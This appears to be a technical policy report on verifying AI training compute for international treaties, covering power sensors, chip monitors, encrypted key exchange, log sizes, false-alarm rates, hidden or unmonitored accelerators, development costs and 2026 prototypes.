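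These figures come entirely from simulated power data. Other loads with a regular cycle can also trigger a detection. The method searched for cycles lasting between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, but the example developer updates its weights every 24 seconds, so the method would have to pick up shorter cycles within each update or extend its search to longer ones.

Outside sensors create a privacy problem of their own. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered a model's architecture from a GPU's magnetic emissions. Raw readings should therefore stay on site, in a device that releases only alarms.

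### Outside checks first, monitors later

The strongest argument for starting outside the chip is speed. MIRI wants a system that inspectors could install within weeks or months on chips that developers already own, whereas new chip designs take years. Mistakes would also cost less to fix. A faulty sensor or tap can be unplugged, but a security flaw in the accelerator's silicon may be impossible to fix without replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

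Separate devices are also easier to secure. An accelerator's designers are under pressure to make it fast and release it early, often at the expense of security. A tap or sensor can be simple, and its makers can put security first. MIRI recommends that researchers largely give up on general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust. It cites nuclear arms control, where three decades of work on jointly trusted electronics have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

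Baker and colleagues accept that devices outside the chip have to infer its activity from indirect signs, and so suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly large margin of error. That margin becomes more dangerous over time, as clusters grow and developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. In the example, 5 percent of the cluster's capacity over 28 days is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European Union's threshold for extra duties. Baker and colleagues therefore expect outside checks to be most useful in the early stages of an agreement, and expect built-in features to leave the smallest margins of error eventually.

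That order seems right, as long as the available tools can check the first rules. An early agreement could require certain data centres to run only declared models, which gateways and current sensors could help check. If it also limited training compute, it would need a wide safety margin, or enough replay to make up for what the sensors miss. A developer that wanted to run within 3 percent of the limit would have to wait for a monitor that can measure compute that precisely.

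Outside sensors would still be useful once such monitors were available. If a monitor certified that an accelerator had been idle all night, but the current in its power cable matched heavy computation, inspectors would know to open that accelerator's enclosure first.

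## Running the system across a hundred thousand chips

Most of the experiments described so far used one chip or one server. The example run needs 100,000 monitors that can identify one another, encrypt the traffic between them and keep a joint record. At this scale, a fault that affects a given chip once a year will happen somewhere in the cluster about every five minutes.

### How the monitors exchange keys

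Petrie and Aarne describe how a group of monitors could set up encrypted links before a job starts:

1. The developer declares which accelerators may send data to which others, using a unique identity for each.
2. Each monitor lists the accelerators that its own accelerator will send data to.
3. It looks up the public keys of their monitors, either by asking an outside authority for permission or by using a table stored on the device.
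4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends out the results.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

Public-key encryption is too slow for the data itself, so the procedure uses it only to deliver the session keys. AES-GCM, in which the sender and recipient share one key, then protects the data.

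The table of public keys needs careful protection, because a developer who could add a false entry could make an unmonitored chip pass as a monitored one and report any FLOP count. The manufacturer would normally supply the table, as NVIDIA already does for checking attestations offline. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party that watches the monitors being made publish its own table, so that anyone can compare the tables.

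An outside authority would know about every cluster before the work began, and it could limit how long the accelerators stayed connected or how much data they exchanged. But a list of which accelerators exchange data also reveals how the developer has divided up its model. Local tables seem better for a treaty that only needs verification, with the number of linked accelerators included in the final certificate.

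The key exchange could be slow if every accelerator had to reach every other. Each monitor would encrypt its key 99,999 times and decrypt 99,999 keys from the others, which would take about 200 seconds at a millisecond per operation. In a real run, each accelerator exchanges data directly with far fewer partners. With a few hundred partners each, the setup would take less than a second.

### One key for each sender

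Accelerators often send the same data to many others. With one key per sender, an accelerator that sends 1 GB to the other 71 in its rack encrypts it once, and the network can copy the encrypted data. With a separate key for each recipient, it would have to encrypt 71 GB. AES-GCM also requires that no starting number be used twice with the same key, which is easier to ensure when only one device chooses the numbers for each key.

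The disadvantage is that every recipient holds the sender's key. An attacker who extracts the keys from one monitor in the rack and taps the cables can read everything that the other 71 accelerators send under those keys, including messages meant for other accelerators. If every accelerator in the cluster sent data to every other, one broken monitor would expose all of the traffic.

The attacker could also use the stolen keys to forge messages from those 71 accelerators. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a hash of what it has sent, using its private key, which the recipients don't have. If the monitors did this at every weight update, a forgery would go unnoticed for at most 24 seconds. The monitors would have to account for lost packets, since a recipient that missed one would calculate a different hash and might treat the loss as an attack.

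Signatures don't stop the attacker from reading the traffic. A sender could limit how much the attacker can read by using a different key for each small group of recipients, but it would then have to encrypt some data several times.

### Switches that do arithmetic

Some network switches can add up gradients as well as forward data. Accelerators have to sum their gradients to average them, and if they do this by passing pieces around a ring, each one sends nearly twice as much data as its gradient contains. With a feature such as NVIDIA's SHARP, the switch does the addition, so each accelerator sends its gradient only once.

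A switch can't add numbers that AES-GCM has encrypted. It has to decrypt them, add them and encrypt the result, so Petrie and Aarne would make each such switch a full member of the encrypted cluster, with its own monitor and keys. At nine switches per rack, the example cluster would have about 12,500 more devices to protect. Each would decrypt gradients from 72 accelerators, which makes it a better target for a thief than an accelerator. The developer could instead turn off in-switch addition and accept the extra network traffic.

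The random checks that Petrie and Aarne propose for overloaded links would greatly reduce the computation needed to authenticate NVLink traffic. Checking one block in 1,000 would reduce the load on a Rubin GPU from 3 TB to 3 GB per second, about 1.5 percent of what one encryption engine can handle. A gradient for a trillion-weight model contains about 500 million blocks of 4 KB, so a developer that falsified a whole gradient would almost certainly fail a check. Because the method leaves the data unencrypted, it is best suited to links inside a sealed rack.

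### How large the log becomes

The monitors also have to record what the accelerators did. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that each accelerator performs ten operations per second and that a monitor can describe each one in 1 KB. For 100,000 accelerators, the compute graph would then grow by:

100,000 × 10 × 1 KB = 1 GB per second

For a million accelerators, it would grow by 10 GB per second. Petrie and Aarne note that this is faster than a solid-state drive can write.

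Ten operations per second looks far too low. The example run involves about 9 × 10^13 large matrix multiplications, if each multiplies two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices. Spread over 100,000 accelerators and 28 days, that is about 370 per accelerator per second. A Rubin GPU at 40 percent of its 8-bit rate could do about 6,400 per second, and training programs also run many smaller operations. A designer should therefore plan for roughly 10,000 operations per second.

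| Operations per accelerator per second | Growth of the cluster's log | Full log after 28 days | Each accelerator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 GB per second | 2.4 million GB | 24 GB |
| 370 | 37 GB per second | 90 million GB | 0.9 TB |
| 10,000 | 1 TB per second | 2.4 billion GB | 24 TB |

Training is repetitive, which should make the entries easier to shorten. The developer could describe the sequence of operations for a layer once, and the monitors could refer to that description. If this shortened the average entry from 1 KB to 32 bytes, the highest figure would fall from 1 TB to 32 GB per second. Mixture-of-experts models would benefit less because their routing changes with every batch.

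### What each monitor has to summarise

Even at the highest rate, each accelerator's log is 24 TB, which fits on a few drives beside it. But no single monitor could read a terabyte per second, so each monitor has to reduce its part of the log to a summary. For a FLOP limit, the summary can be the running count that the interlocks already pass along with the data.

A rule about reinforcement learning is harder to check this way because the monitors would have to follow data from the accelerators that generated the answers, through those that scored them, to those that updated the weights. Petrie and Aarne expect the monitors to divide such checks, perhaps each time the developer saves the weights, but the method would depend on the rule. Each accelerator's summary would need to include at least hashes of the data it sent and received. The monitors could then confirm that one accelerator's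 recorded output was the next one's input.

The developer must not be able to rewrite the detailed logs afterwards. A hash tree can prevent this with very little overhead. After each weight update, every monitor hashes its own log. One device then hashes the 100,000 hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash is left after 17 rounds. Changing any log would change that final hash. To prove later that a particular log was part of the tree, the developer supplies the log and the 17 hashes (544 bytes) needed to recalculate the final hash. For 100,000 updates, the final hashes take up 3.2 MB.

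The detailed logs could stay in the data centre. Petrie and Aarne compare them to an aircraft's black box, which investigators open only after an accident. They also suggest giving regulators the logs after a delay, when the developer's methods are no longer new.

### Eleven thousand false alarms an hour

Kimpson's test of a current sensor implied about 11,000 false alarms an hour across the example cluster. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on one alarm, and the result is statistically consistent with anything from about 300 to 60,000 an hour. Even 300 an hour would overwhelm a team of inspectors.

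Ten inspectors living near the data centre could investigate 40 alarms a day if each handled four. A hundred thousand accelerators would stay within that limit only if each averaged no more than one false alarm every 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years. That is about 7,000 times less often than in Kimpson's test.

Visits by a foreign government would be much rarer. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the negotiations over a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The two numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept rather than a technical calculation. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year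 left out underground tests. Seven visits a year to the example cluster would allow one for every 125 million accelerator-hours, so almost every alarm would have to be resolved without a visit.

Counting alarms across the whole cluster would make it much easier to tell real violations from false alarms, because a violation that matters needs many accelerators at once. If each false alarm lasted 20 seconds, about 60 accelerators would be in alarm at any moment. Chance alone would almost never raise that number above 150, whereas a secret job on 1,000 accelerators would raise it above 1,000. A job on fewer than 100 accelerators could escape notice, but 100 accelerators running at full speed for 28 days can do only 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/400 of the limit.

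That calculation assumes the false alarms are independent. A software update could set off thousands at once, though inspectors could treat them as one incident. Gradual changes would cause more trouble. If the mix of users' requests varied over the day, the normal number of alarms would vary too, and inspectors would have to set their threshold higher.

The remaining alarms could go through automatic checks before a person looked at them. If the monitor's record were enough to explain all but one false alarm in 1,000, about 270 a day would remain. If rerunning a few seconds of the disputed work resolved nine in ten of those, 27 a day would be left, which the ten inspectors could handle. These success rates are guesses, and nobody has measured them on a large cluster. An unfamiliar but permitted job might also make every check fail at once. The checks would also cause the system to miss more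 real violations. If each of three checks detects 95 percent of violations, only 86 percent would be detected by all three.

### Accelerators that fail during the run

At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, something would interrupt the example run about every half hour. In the simplest arrangement, all accelerators then go back to the last saved weights and repeat the work done since. If the developer saves the weights after every ten updates, which take four minutes, the accelerators repeat two minutes of work per interruption on average, adding about 7 percent to the run's length.

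The accelerators' counters would include work discarded after a failure, which could make a permitted run look like a violation. A run that should total 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP would show 1.03 × 10^26. To avoid this, the developer could save the weights more often or leave a wider margin below the limit. It could also restart every accelerator after a failure and resume from the saved weights' certificate, which doesn't include the discarded work.

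Restarting also gives every accelerator a new session identity, so each restart would add 100,000 entries to the FLOP log. Over 1,300 interruptions, the log would grow from 2.8 MB to about 3.8 GB, which is too much for accelerators to attach to every message. The monitors could avoid this by replacing the entries for finished sessions with one signed subtotal. This wouldn't cause double counting as long as every accelerator resumed from the same saved weights and used the same subtotal.

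A broken accelerator may be unable to send a final report, but this hardly matters for a limit on one model's total compute. The other monitors already have its count from the last data it sent, and any computation it did afterwards never reached the model. Petrie and Aarne chose a running log partly because a final count across the whole cluster would be difficult if some accelerators had gone offline.

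It matters much more if the verifier also wants to rule out undeclared work. The developer could report 5,000 accelerators as broken and secretly use them for something else. Running at full speed for 28 days, those accelerators could perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European Union's threshold. That many failures would be suspicious, since the Llama 3 figures imply only about 1,000 in that time, but an extra 200 might not be. Inspectors would therefore need to confirm that accelerators reported as broken are switched off.

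The monitors can fail too, and a broken interlock cuts off its accelerator. If each monitor failed once a century, the cluster would have about three more interruptions a day on top of the usual 48. If each failed once a decade, it would have 27 more. Monitors that are reliable by the standards of ordinary electronics could still slow the run noticeably.

### Accelerators that never had a monitor

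If the developer had another 20,000 accelerators in a secret building and ran them at 40 percent utilization, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than five months. Every certificate from the declared cluster could still be accurate.

The key exchange would at least keep hidden accelerators out of the declared run. A monitor encrypts data only for devices whose public keys are in the table, so an unregistered accelerator can't decrypt what registered devices send. Anything it computed would have to enter the cluster as outside data, which the interlocks log, so hidden accelerators would have to train a model by themselves.

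Unmonitored chips would also be common when a treaty began, simply because developers bought them before monitors existed. As companies add newer chips, the old ones become a smaller part of the total. If total capacity grows by a factor of g each year, their share after t years is:

share = 1 ÷ g^t

If capacity grew 2.5-fold each year, the older chips would make up 6 percent of the total after three years, or 30 percent if it grew only 1.5-fold each year. Petrie and Aarne likewise note that if growth slowed, old chips would stay useful for frontier work longer than Epoch AI estimates.

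Even a small share of unmonitored chips can be dangerous, since 1 percent of ten million accelerators is enough to build a second cluster the size of the example. The parties would have to register the older chips and fit monitors to them, shut them down, or accept the risk. Petrie and Aarne consider add-on monitors especially important for countries that can't buy NVIDIA's newest chips, since monitors built into those chips would never reach those countries. According to War on the Rocks, an agreement between the United States and China would also depend on other countries that host chips or cloud services.

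### Four projects and their cost

Petrie and Aarne divide the development work into four projects, with a total budget of $10 million to $100 million. The last column of the table lists the closest work so far.

| Project | Person-years | Result | Closest work by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2 to 10 | A design for existing accelerators, with rules for repairs | TamperSec's enclosures, with no published test results |
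| Trustworthy monitor | 12 to 44 | A review of existing NICs and an open design that NIC makers can build in | OpenTitan and Caliptra, which cover only the small security core |
| Accurate compute graph | About 24 | A language for describing the work, and ways to check each operation | Replay audits on models with up to 14 billion weights |
| Automatic rule checks | 14 or more | Programs that turn many monitors' logs into a verdict | Classifiers tested on servers with up to eight GPUs |

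The total is between 52 and 92 person-years, or more if the advanced rule checks are difficult. A team of 30 could do that in two to three years if everyone could work in parallel, which is partly possible. For example, the compute graph ultimately needs a trustworthy monitor, but engineers could develop the graph on an ordinary programmable NIC and add the security later. If the compute graph proved too hard, Petrie and Aarne would keep the monitor and enclosure and use a classifier instead.

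The lower end of the budget, $10 million, looks unrealistic. It comes to about $190,000 for each of the 52 person-years, which would leave little or nothing for making test chips or hiring people to attack them. The estimates also omit the work of combining the four results and installing them in data centres.

In an essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, a flexHEG co-author proposes a three-year public programme costing about $30 million. The programme would aim to build a prototype that works under realistic conditions, then hand the design over to industry. The essay argues that scattered academic grants would be too slow, and that no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives to develop the technology alone.

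Equipping one large cluster could cost more than developing the system, even if development cost $100 million. At $30,000 each, the example's 100,000 accelerators would cost $3 billion. If developers tolerated a 5 percent increase in that cost under regulation, each accelerator's monitor and enclosure could cost up to $1,500, or $150 million for the cluster.

### The 2027 target

Petrie and Aarne wanted monitors ready by 2027 because companies were planning huge data centres for 2025 to 2030, and developers might still be using those centres well after that. They estimated that add-on monitors or new firmware would take two to four years if they proved easy to integrate, so a major project started in January 2027 would deliver them between 2029 and 2031. They estimated that accelerators with built-in monitors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips, which from the same start date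 would mean late 2030 to late 2034.

The same estimates suggest that missing the 2027 target would be a serious but temporary setback. Chips installed in 2027 should lose most of their value for frontier training by about 2031, and monitors could be added to later generations. Until then, a treaty would have to rely on cruder checks.

No project described so far combines an interlock, a protected enclosure and automatic rule checks in one working system. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, by the blogger David (in Somerville) (2026), judged on December 1 that the technical tools for verification were not ready to deploy. David, who isn't an expert in the field, expects a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work.

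### Prototypes in late 2026

Two groups are testing parts of such a system on real servers. The engineering company Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of NVIDIA H200s to record network traffic and rerun some of the work, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. It is also studying power measurements and ways to wipe a machine's memory. Lucid Computing has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team of attackers controls the technical side of the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, which should provide better evidence than a company's own tests.

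Amodo lists three claims that such tools might verify: that a cluster is running only finished models, that it is running a particular approved model, and that training follows agreed code and data. None of them is a limit on total FLOP. Amodo asks companies and governments to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim. Engineers can't finalise a monitor until that decision is made.

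Private investors have begun to fund this technology, though mostly for products that ordinary customers want. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that Lucid, which has 15 employees, raised $13 million in November to sell proof of where an AI model runs. A bank might pay for evidence that its data stayed in Europe. A treaty monitor also has to measure how much computation the chips perform and resist tampering by their owner, which few customers need.

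Anthropic has released openly licensed code for FlashProve, its system for proving which model gave an answer. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the published paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code all match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

The research community is small but growing. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, where about 40 people met to plan verification for AI treaties. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026*, which the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held alongside a major computer security conference.

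Political interest rose that summer, but it fell well short of a funded programme to build monitors. On July 28, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers sent a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues responded with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which made faster development of verification technology one of seven areas for American action. They weren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, but wanted the tools to exist in case it became necessary.

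Chipmakers have added tamper protection where they see a market for it. AMD, for example, has announced Versal TR, a family of tamper-resistant chips with reprogrammable logic. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains that a second die full of sensors covers the back of the main one, where an attacker could otherwise watch the transistors with infrared light or disturb them with a laser. If someone removes the sensor die, the chip won't start. The chip also has circuits for post-quantum signatures.

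A chip like AMD's Versal TR could serve as the monitor beside a frontier training accelerator. AMD is aiming it at defence and data-centre networking, among other markets. According to TechRadar, AMD warns that the chip is tamper-resistant but not tamper-proof. Engineers could start development now on the standard versions, which have the same layout and logic, and switch to the protected ones later. But AMD doesn't expect to have samples of Versal TR until the second half of 2027, so a monitor that used it would miss the 2027 target for large-scale deployment even if the rest of the system were finished.
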